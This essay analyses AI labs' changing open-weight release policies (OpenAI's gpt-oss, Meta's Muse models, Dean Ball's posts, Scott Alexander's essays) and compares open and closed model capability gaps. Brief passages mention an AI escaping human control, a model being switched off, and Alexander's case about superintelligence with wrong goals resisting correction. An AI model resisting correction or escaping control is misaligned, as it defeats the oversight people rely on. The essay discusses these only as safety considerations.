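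Anthropic has since made competition a formal part of its safety policy. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development of a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it released Claude after ChatGPT. Releasing a second early chatbot added little risk, but releasing a second model that can help someone build a weapon could add a lot, especially if its safeguards are weaker than the first model's.

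## Altman's "wrong side of history" remark and OpenAI's return to open weights

Brin and Amodei were looking back on chatbots that their companies had kept from the public, while the argument at OpenAI was about weights. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been wrong to share so much. Sam Altman, its chief executive, took the opposite view in January 2025, when he said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. Six months later the company published its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

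### Sutskever's regret about openness

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without explaining how it had built the model. When The Verge asked Sutskever why the company had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that AGI would eventually be extremely powerful, so it made no sense to open-source it. He also predicted that everyone would find this obvious within a few years (Fortune, 2023).

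Sutskever also gave competition as a reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, he ranked it as the main reason. He said GPT-4 had been hard to develop and many companies wanted to do the same thing.

His comments on the risks a month later fit that ranking. Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) summarises a talk in which he said that openness keeps power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but that open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible. He did not think the models of the day were that capable yet, so danger can hardly have been the main reason for closing GPT-4. He could have defended the secrecy as practice for later models, as some OpenAI staff had done with GPT-2, but competition is the simpler explanation.

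Sutskever's "We were wrong" sounds like an admission that OpenAI had made a mistake at the time. That is a defensible judgment of its original commitment to openness, because OpenAI had been trying to build AGI from the start and could have foreseen that it might one day have something too dangerous to share. But his argument does not show that any particular early release was a mistake, since it can be right to publish a weak model even if it is wrong to promise to publish every later one.

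Secrecy also hurt other researchers. The Verge's article, which downes.ca reproduces, described the first reactions to GPT-4's closed release as mostly negative. Schmidt, of the company Nomic AI, objected that outsiders could not see what data OpenAI had trained the model on.

### What Altman said, and what he left out

On 31 January 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders answered questions from the public on Reddit. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, a user asked whether the company would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". Altman said yes, they were discussing it. He wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and added that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy.

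In the rest of his reply, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter was not the company's highest priority at the time. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), leaves out these qualifications and makes his personal opinion sound more like an admission by the company.

Altman did not retract any particular decision. He didn't mention the staged release of GPT-2, which had ended with the full weights public, or name a later model that OpenAI should have published. The question was about both weights and research, so it isn't clear which he meant by "here". OpenAI had also continued to publish some models that were not language models, such as CLIP, which matches images with descriptions.

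The phrase "wrong side of history" is an odd way to admit a mistake, because it refers to how things turned out, or how Altman expected them to turn out. A decision can be reasonable when it is made and still end up on the wrong side of history. To show that OpenAI had been wrong at the time, Altman would have needed to name a model it could have published safely and say what publishing it would have achieved.

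On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison (2026) published an extract. EleutherAI was already publishing language models by then, so such a release might well have added little risk.

Altman does not mention safety in the extract, however. He wanted to act soon, before Stability, the company behind Stable Diffusion, "or someone else does". He thought a release would discourage others from publishing equally powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A newcomer would struggle to attract users or investors with a model no better than one OpenAI was giving away.

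The first aim is not purely commercial, since someone worried about the spread of dangerous models might also want to discourage other releases. The second is hard to read as anything but commercial. Because Altman was writing privately to his board, the email is probably better evidence of his motives than his public remarks on Reddit.

The email also makes it less clear how much Altman changed his mind, because he had proposed an open language model more than two years before he said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history. Sutskever's remark to The Verge came between the two, and it may reflect a disagreement inside the company that continued into 2025. Sutskever had left by then, but Altman said some of his colleagues still disagreed with him.

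### DeepSeek, customers and a shrinking lead

Most reporters explained the remark by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had published the weights of its reasoning model R1 earlier that month. The timing makes this plausible, and Altman acknowledged in the same Reddit session that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025). But he did not give DeepSeek as the reason in his reply about weights.

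OpenAI explained its decision two months later, when it announced that it would publish a model. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that startups and developers had asked for models they could adapt to special tasks or run on their own machines with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company could use such a model.

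Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI returned to open weights because business customers wanted flexibility and transparency, and because a completely closed approach was becoming harder to justify as competitors caught up. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, saw the move as an admission that value was shifting from models to the systems that organisations build around them (Fortune, 2025). Databricks hosts and customises models for businesses, so Rao had a commercial interest in this view.

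| Possible cause | What Altman or OpenAI said | What others inferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | It had reduced OpenAI's lead | It prompted the remark about history |
| Customer demand | Startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run themselves | Businesses wanted more flexibility and transparency |
| A narrower lead | Altman acknowledged it, but not as a reason to publish weights | A fully closed approach had become hard to justify |
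| Value moving from models to applications | Nothing in these statements | OpenAI needed a presence beyond its closed models |

Customer demand explains why an open model would be useful to OpenAI, but it explains less well why Altman spoke up in January 2025, since companies had wanted control of their data for years. That demand became more of a threat when good free alternatives arrived. According to Heath's *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop*, an OpenAI researcher told reporters that most of the company's customers were already using open models by the time gpt-oss came out.

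A rival's release can change the commercial case for publishing a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose $60 million in sales by publishing one of its older models and gain $20 million from new users who later buy something else. It would do better to keep the model closed. If a rival then publishes an equally good one, the company loses $50 million of those sales anyway. Publishing would now cost it only $10 million and still bring in $20 million.

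The rival's release also lowers the marginal risk of publishing, so a company would become more willing to publish whether it cared only about safety or only about money. It is therefore very hard to tell from OpenAI's behaviour after R1 which consideration mattered more. My guess is money, given the 2022 email, but the safety argument for staying closed had also weakened.

### The delays before gpt-oss

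On 31 March 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model with reasoning capabilities "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). The company would first ask developers what they wanted. Reuters pointed out that an open-weight model is not strictly open source, although Altman had used that term on Reddit.

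The company then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman said that the research team had done "something unexpected" and that the model would come later in the summer, according to PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist*. He implied that the result would be worth the wait, so this delay seems to have been about quality.

On 11 July, a few days before the planned release, Altman wrote that OpenAI was delaying it a second time to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote in the post, which is reproduced in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). Aidan Clark, one of OpenAI's research leaders, likewise said, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI can deprecate, or retire from service, any model that runs only on its own servers.

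OpenAI held back its new open-weight model for 25 days to run extra tests, compared with nine months for the full GPT-2. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests changed the model or only confirmed what the company already believed, but such a short delay does little harm.

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including for profit. It compressed most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, so the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. The larger model performed about as well as o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI was already selling.

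Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted "it's been a long time" since the company's last open model and called such models complementary to its other products. This was a modest version of the new strategy Altman had asked for. OpenAI would give away a good model and keep selling access to its best ones. Sutskever might have accepted that even in 2023, since his safety objection was to opening powerful future models.

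On release day, Altman gave a broader justification than Lightcap had. He expected innovation to speed up and many more people to do important work, and wrote that OpenAI believed "far more good than bad will come from it", according to Sherwood News. This claim about the total balance of benefits and harms went well beyond anything the company had measured.

### The safety study

OpenAI measured how dangerous someone could deliberately make gpt-oss. People who download the weights can retrain them beyond OpenAI's control, so testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests would be a poor measure of what a determined person could get from it.

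*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares OpenAI's deliberately altered models with the company's own danger thresholds and with existing open models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*, the altered models did not reach those thresholds in areas such as bioweapons development. OpenAI did not expect gpt-oss to outdo existing open models by much in biology.

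Both comparisons were useful because a model can pass one and fail the other. A model might fall below the threshold but still be far more dangerous than anything else publicly available, or exceed it but add no danger because someone had already published an equally capable model. In the second case, the earlier release would be the one to worry about.

Altman also mentioned that gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's best closed models on internal safety benchmarks. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those benchmarks matter for ordinary users, who will run the model as released, but the worst cases involve people who will modify it.

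With this study, OpenAI addressed Jack Clark's complaint about the missing experiments on GPT-2, this time running the experiment before it published the weights. Clark had also warned against predicting misuse by imagining an evil OpenAI, and in this study the company deliberately took roughly that role. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, since few criminals have OpenAI's staff or computing power, but it doesn't predict what people would usually do with the model.

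OpenAI's worst-case estimate depends on how well the company imitated an attacker in the summer of 2025. The weights will still be available when someone invents a better training method or connects the model to tools that did not exist then. OpenAI can repeat the test for gpt-oss, but it could do little if it found a higher risk.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has published more open weights since gpt-oss, mostly for narrow purposes. In October 2025 it released versions of the two gpt-oss models that classify content according to a safety policy the user supplies (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A website could use one to check posts against its own rules. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text (OpenAI, model card, 2026). It has also put a small research model with 0.4 billion weights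 online.

None of these is a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. They are useful, and a tool for masking names and addresses is hard to misuse. OpenAI also loses little revenue by releasing them, because hardly anyone pays for ChatGPT to redact documents. OpenAI's record since August 2025 is more consistent with Altman's remark that open weights were not the highest priority than with his remark that the company had been on the wrong side of history.

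### Dean Ball's posts

In the summer of 2026 Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, set off a public argument about open weights. Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and often criticized both government and industry. In June he told Axios that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which would work on the company's policy for its most advanced models and on its internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

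On 17 July Ball posted six observations on X about Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights (reproduced in onusoz 2026). Ball thought the model was very good and was surprised that the Chinese government allowed companies to publish models of that quality. He said he might be fine with it himself at this level of marginal risk. He wrote that such models probably made the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for anyone to notice, and that at some point they would be capable enough that people would notice.

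Most of the post was about economics. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down by discouraging companies from spending on it. If customers can get something almost as good for free, a developer is less likely to earn back what it spends on the next model. Altman had reasoned in much the same way in 2022, when he expected a free model from OpenAI to make it harder for newcomers to raise money. In 2026 the free models were Chinese, and OpenAI's investors were among those with reason to worry.

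The argument is plausible for spending on training, but AI spending also includes the computers that run finished models. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expected other companies to host Kimi K3 on hardware they already owned. More use of open models could increase demand for chips. Whether total spending falls depends on which effect is larger, and Ball offered no figures.

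He also feared that a world dominated by open-weight models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. He said that every advocate of open weights he had met eventually conceded this. That claim is hard to check, and the developer of Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample to the prediction, since it can still sell subscriptions and API access after publishing the weights.

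The passage that caused the trouble was Ball's guess that the Trump administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. The administration would not need to ban the models, because agencies could issue vague warnings, which "needn't be that well justified", until banks and other regulated businesses stayed away.

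David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, called it unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon. He accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and said they had now revealed that aim. Ball then explained that he had been making a prediction, not recommending a policy. He said he supported open models until AI became too dangerous to release openly, and that he would be sad when that day came. Both replies appear in ifeng's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

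Ball's explanation is mostly consistent with the original. He had written "I would guess", and he had already said he could accept open weights at Kimi K3's level of risk. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* likewise described him as personally supportive of open models. But he had also called the strategy the best one available and explained how an administration could carry it out without going too far, so people understandably took it for advice. The correction clarified what he meant without changing his position on releasing weights.

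There is also no good reason to treat the posts as OpenAI's position. Sacks did so, and a senior policy employee's opinions are some evidence of how people at a company think. But Ball wrote in the first person on a personal account, and had been a critic of the industry long before OpenAI hired him. When his team started a blog in August, Ball (2026) stated in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog's posts would give their authors' views, not the company's. That notice came a month after the posts on X and covers only the blog.

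Ball's rule is to support open models until they become too dangerous, but if people wait until they notice the danger, the weights that caused it will already be public. Somebody has to recognise the dangerous model before its release, which means testing it much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss and deciding beforehand what result would stop the release. Sutskever, Altman and Ball all seem to accept that there is a point at which open release becomes too dangerous, but they have said much less about where it is.

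### The open-weights letter

A week after Ball's posts, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, while the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August, including OpenAI, which joined after the first signatories. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not safe either, because these can fail or be misused, and outsiders may be unable to detect it.

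Before OpenAI signed the letter, Altman had said only that he was glad to see support for open-weight models, according to a paraphrase in The State of AI. The State of AI described this as mild for someone whose company had not signed, and noted that OpenAI would benefit if the government restricted its foreign competitors. Brockman had also been careful. On 23 July he told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not oppose a ban outright, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

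OpenAI also had a selfish reason to sign. Forlini suggested that it feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. The fear was realistic because the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it could release one of its own. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some of OpenAI's competition, but it would also have strengthened a power the government could use against OpenAI. It is unclear from the signature how OpenAI weighed these two effects.

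Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei also opposed a ban, but he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In 2023 Sutskever would probably have agreed with him. By signing, OpenAI associated itself with the more hopeful view, though companies often sign joint letters without agreeing with every sentence.

Altman has also complained that people who are nervous about AI want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". The connection to open models is the TechRadar reporter's own, and the quoted words could apply to almost any restriction.

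The letter was about what governments should permit and did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything. In August Meta, which had by then turned towards closed models, promised to open the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. OpenAI's research page lists nine releases and announcements between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and several smaller models, but no open-weight model. The list may be incomplete, but it would probably include a new general-purpose open model.

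## Meta's turn from open to closed models

Meta moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It had published weights for its Llama language models since February 2023, but in April 2026 it kept the first model of its new Muse series closed. By October it had opened two Muse models while selling access to a better one.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set out the company's position in letters from July 2025 and August 2026. He promised in the first letter that Meta would be more careful about what it releases openly, and he argued at length for openness in the second. He did not call any earlier release a mistake in either letter.

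### The July 2025 letter

Llama set Meta apart from companies that only sold access to their models. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, although rivals earned more money. Meta could afford that because its income comes from advertising.

This worked best while Llama was the strongest free model. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* (2025) that "the real wake-up call" came when Meta lost its lead in open weights to DeepSeek. Zuckerberg took personal charge of the company's AI work. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for more than $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new team (MediaPost, *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*).

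Zuckerberg's first letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, followed on 30 July. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. He wanted its benefits shared as broadly as possible, but expected it to "raise novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. That was a fair reading, but Zuckerberg named no particular danger and no test that a model would have to pass before Meta published it, so Meta could have kept everything open or closed everything and still claimed to have been careful.

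The letter is closest to the kind of revision in which a policy was right at the time but may be wrong in the future. Zuckerberg was writing about future superintelligence and did not mention Llama.

### What Meta has opened and what it has kept

Meta launched Muse Spark eight months later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model built for the company's own apps and offered to selected partners to try through an API. Meta wrote that it hoped to "open-source future versions". Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

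| Model | Date | Terms at release |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed; in Meta's apps, with an API for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed; through Meta's API and its programming tool, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed; for Muse Code subscribers |
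| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, with some limits on commercial use |

Glimmer is a small model that runs on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, that is, by training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, about seven times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Meta had been calling it Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises the freedom to run it at home, but that takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will presumably use it through a hosting company. They still gain some independence from Meta, since they can switch hosts if one drops the model or raises its price.

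Meta promised the Spark 1.2 weights on 10 August, when, according to Nolan, it was the company's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks. Meta released them 66 days after the promise, by which time it had surpassed the model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published three days before the weights, introduces Wonder and Wonder Full as the company's most capable models and also mentions a Muse Spark 1.3.

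Meta kept its promise but no longer gave away its best model. In the Spark Open announcement, it wrote that it wanted everyone to have "access to the best models", which fits its release policy only if access includes paying for Wonder. OpenAI had reached a similar arrangement by moving in the opposite direction, from closed models toward open ones, when it released gpt-oss.

### Whether danger explains the closed models

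Wang gave the most direct explanation in October 2026, when he said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports his statement from a Bloomberg article and does not say what he meant by performance.

Security could be a good reason to keep Wonder closed, but it doesn't explain well why Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed. Meta called that model small and fast by design. *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the launch, found that it lagged in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks by itself, and these skills matter most for breaking into computers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported strong safeguards in every risk category the company had measured, and found that the model was not autonomous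 enough to escape human control.

Some of those safeguards worked only because the model was closed. Meta monitored live traffic and added protections inside its apps, which it could not do for a copy on someone else's computer. The company might therefore have judged Muse Spark safe to host but unsafe to publish. It did not say so in April, and half a year later it published a newer version.

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public. It reported that the model met the company's thresholds for release and promised a full evaluation report. Meta did not say whether anyone had tried to remove the safeguards through further training, a test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

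Meta had a written procedure for such decisions, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it published alongside the first Muse Spark. The framework covers three catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Evaluators first test a model without its safeguards and compare it with similar models from Meta and others. If the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only after adding safeguards and checking that they work. Meta then estimates the remaining risk.

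This is the closest Meta comes to a stopping condition, and it is more specific than anything in the July 2025 letter. The comparison with other models also lets Meta consider marginal risk. But Meta applies the same standards to open and closed models, and a model that passes may be released either way. The framework can therefore explain why Meta would hold back a dangerous model, but not why it would keep a model closed after finding it safe enough for the public to use.

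### Zuckerberg's case for openness in August 2026

Zuckerberg's second letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, mixes claims about safety with claims about business and national power. His central safety claim is that people are safest when no person, company or government has far better AI than everyone else. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, but that courts would become fairer than they are now if everybody had one.

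Most of Zuckerberg's argument is for wide access, which a free chatbot also provides. Open weights add something only if people need protection from the provider, which could otherwise change or withdraw the model. His worry about concentrated power should apply to Meta too, and it is a stronger reason to publish Wonder's weights than to sell access to the model.

He wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". Kitson contrasts similar remarks on a podcast with Meta's decision to keep Wonder proprietary. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because Meta sells customers the use of Wonder and so is not keeping the model for itself.

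On cybersecurity, Zuckerberg argued that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws and fix them. He expected defenders to have more computing power than attackers and therefore get more from the same model. That is probably true of a government facing a small gang, but less likely for a small hospital, which has to fix every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one.

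His own proposal accounts for part of this problem. He wanted labs to give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it could repair critical systems before the finished models came out. Defenders would hardly need this head start if it were always safe to release a model to everyone at once.

He was more cautious about biology, where he saw few precedents. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered. If "harmful examples" began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". He also wanted governments to control dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge.

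With open weights, waiting for examples has the same weakness as Dean Ball's rule, because the warning would come after the release. The good record of past decades also comes from a time when making such compounds took more expertise, and the dispute is about whether AI removes that obstacle.

The business and national arguments are easier to separate out:

- American open models should lead the world, because much of the world's AI use will depend on open models.
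- Washington should remove restrictions on training data that, he said, put American labs at a disadvantage.
- Developers should be free to use distillation, since people may "learn from anything you can observe".
- Governments should not restrict foreign open models, because that would leave people with worse AI.

The middle two would directly help Meta, whether or not they helped anyone else. Nolan also suggested other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness could help it regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support.

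One passage in the letter makes a better case for closed models than for open ones. Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, and that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against rules that would slow American labs, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish its newest model. As an invented example, if a model earns $30 million a month while it is the best available and $5 million a month once others have caught up, waiting two months to publish it could preserve up to $50 million in sales. After that, the company loses far less by publishing it. A company that reasoned this way would sell its newest model and give away an older one, which is what Meta did in October.

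### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Several changes at Meta between Llama and Muse could explain its turn to closed models, but the record supports some explanations much better than others.

| Explanation | What the record contains | How well it accounts for closing models |
|---|---|---|
| New safety risks | Zuckerberg raised them in 2025, and Wang cited security in 2026 | Plausible for Wonder, weak for the first Muse Spark |
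| Rebuilding the AI lab | Zuckerberg linked the return to open releases to the new lab being ready | Explains a pause, but not why Wonder is closed |
| Llama's reception | Ars Technica described a middling reaction from users and in rankings | A reason to build something new, which could still have been open |
| New leadership | Meta put Wang in charge of its AI revival | The timing fits, but that alone does not show a cause |
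| Rivals' use of Meta's models | Zuckerberg defended learning from other companies' models | Little support |

Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) says Zuckerberg gave responsibility to Wang, a 28-year-old start-up founder, instead of a veteran researcher. MediaPost reported that Wang drives AI decisions at Meta, and under the April framework he approves releases as chief AI officer. He was in a position to close Muse Spark. But Zuckerberg signed both letters, and the second, which came while Wang was still in charge, commits Meta to more openness.

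Meta probably didn't close its models mainly to stop rivals from building on them. Wang told reporters that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, the company's largest open Muse model, and that he regarded foreign adoption of its core principles as a good thing. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that Meta got tired of helping its competitors, since DeepSeek had taken its lead, and it might want to keep them away from its newest model.

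Kitson adds that open releases fit the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork if they pose no systemic risk. This exemption may have been a small attraction for Glimmer. Muse Spark Open may not count as truly open source because it restricts commercial use, and it would not be exempt if regulators considered it a systemic risk.

### A change of course without an admission

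In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its Superintelligence Labs were "up and running". By writing "resume", he acknowledged that Meta had stopped. His explanation was organisational and did not mention the safety concerns from the year before. If those concerns had caused the pause, readers would expect him to say how Meta had dealt with them; otherwise, the 2025 warning was about models that Meta had yet to build.

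The one thing the letter calls a mistake is restricting the current open-source ecosystem. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta "continues to be strongly supportive of open source", as if the policy had never changed. Wang's remark that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed also obscures the change, as if the company had always done so. The remark describes Meta's practice in October 2026 well enough, but MediaPost had called Meta the largest American company to let others modify its frontier models.

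Sutskever and Altman had at least judged OpenAI's past, though vaguely. Zuckerberg defended openness in general but reserved the right to make exceptions, so he never had to decide whether publishing Llama had been right.

In the August letter, Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's board would now approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. That could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, if the directors are willing to resist a founder who controls the company. As Zuckerberg described it, the board judges whether a release is safe, so management could still keep a safe model closed for commercial reasons.

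## Critics who became less worried about open weights

While OpenAI and Meta were changing their release policies, some outsiders who had feared open AI became less worried about it. Jack Clark moved in that direction in 2024, when he came out against restricting open models. The blogger Scott Alexander is a clearer case. He wrote an essay against open AI in 2015 and another in 2026 explaining why he had become neutral about open weights.

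The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Stephen Casper also argue for tolerating open weights, at least for now. Neither presents this as a change of mind, so they don't count as critics who became less worried, but their arguments help test whether Alexander's calm is justified.

### Alexander's objection in 2015

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, Sam Altman promised that anything it developed would be available to everyone. He expected the many good users of AI to contain the few bad ones. Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that Altman should worry first about whether anyone could control a superintelligent AI, and only then about who would use it.

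He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips the tests, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers all work for Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes what he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on a finished system while Dr. Good is still testing. The least careful developer in the world would then determine how fast everyone else had to move.

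The argument depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from about the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in about a month, leaving no time for many AIs to keep each other in check. The other is that a powerful AI may have the wrong goals and resist correction, in which case nobody can really use it for good or evil.

Alexander didn't claim to know that either assumption was true. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, since the main danger would then be that one owner became too powerful. But he thought this danger was small compared with human extinction. He compared the plan to sending every household instructions for a homemade nuclear bomb that usually explodes while being built.

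### What had changed by 2026

Alexander published *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, a month after Microsoft's open letter in defence of open models. He still doubted that open weights could last, but he preferred to let this become clear by itself rather than spend effort getting them banned.

He explained the change in a short final paragraph. In 2015, he and other critics didn't know how much AI would depend on computing power and training. They assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who got them could run their own leading AI lab. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today can "use it but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening.

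Alexander is saying that one of the 2015 essay's factual assumptions turned out to be false, not that the essay was unreasonable at the time. He is also judging different things in the two essays. OpenAI had promised to share its research, while the 2026 letter was about finished models, and a company can publish a model's weights without revealing how it trained them. Dr. Amoral would learn more from the research. A person could consistently oppose sharing the research and accept sharing the weights, so Alexander has softened less than a comparison of the two essays might suggest.

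His explanation also oversimplifies a little. People do improve open models for particular purposes, and Alexander himself points out that anyone can retrain one to hack. But most of them lack the computers to train a better general model. If open models became good at AI research, hobbyists would still face that limit, but a government or large company with plenty of chips and too few skilled researchers might not.

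He is as afraid of superintelligence as before and still thinks the risk of an AI takeover requires action in advance, but he doubts that open weights add much to that risk.

### How much warning closed models give

Alexander argues that if the leading companies can't make their own AI safe, the situation wouldn't be under control even without open models. If they can, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones, giving people that time to prepare for dangerous open models with help from safe, more capable AIs. He expects defenders to keep an advantage even after that.

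A company may be able to watch and switch off a model that isn't reliably safe, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in July 2026. Nobody could do that with an equally unreliable open model.

Researchers can at least check the six-month figure by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first scored as high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at three months in October 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, put the gap at four months for the period since January 2026.

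Epoch AI's index scores are approximate. The open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. The closed model GPT-5.5, released three days later, has a range of 155 to 166, which overlaps with Kimi K2.6's.

The latest measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. When its weights came out on 4 November, the gap had been only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, as it will until a better open model appears:

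64 + 29 = 93

The 93 days measure how far behind users of open models were in December. The 64 days matter more for Alexander's argument, because the warning period ends when the weights are released. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after the first closed model that was as good, Kimi K3 after 95, DeepSeek-R1 after 130 and Amazon's Ergo after 175.

Open models are further behind in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 first among open models.

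Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a gap of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At the closed rate, a gap of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about

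0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That seems unlikely to happen on schedule, since Epoch AI found that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026.

| Published | Source of the figure | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | Hacking | 4–7 months |
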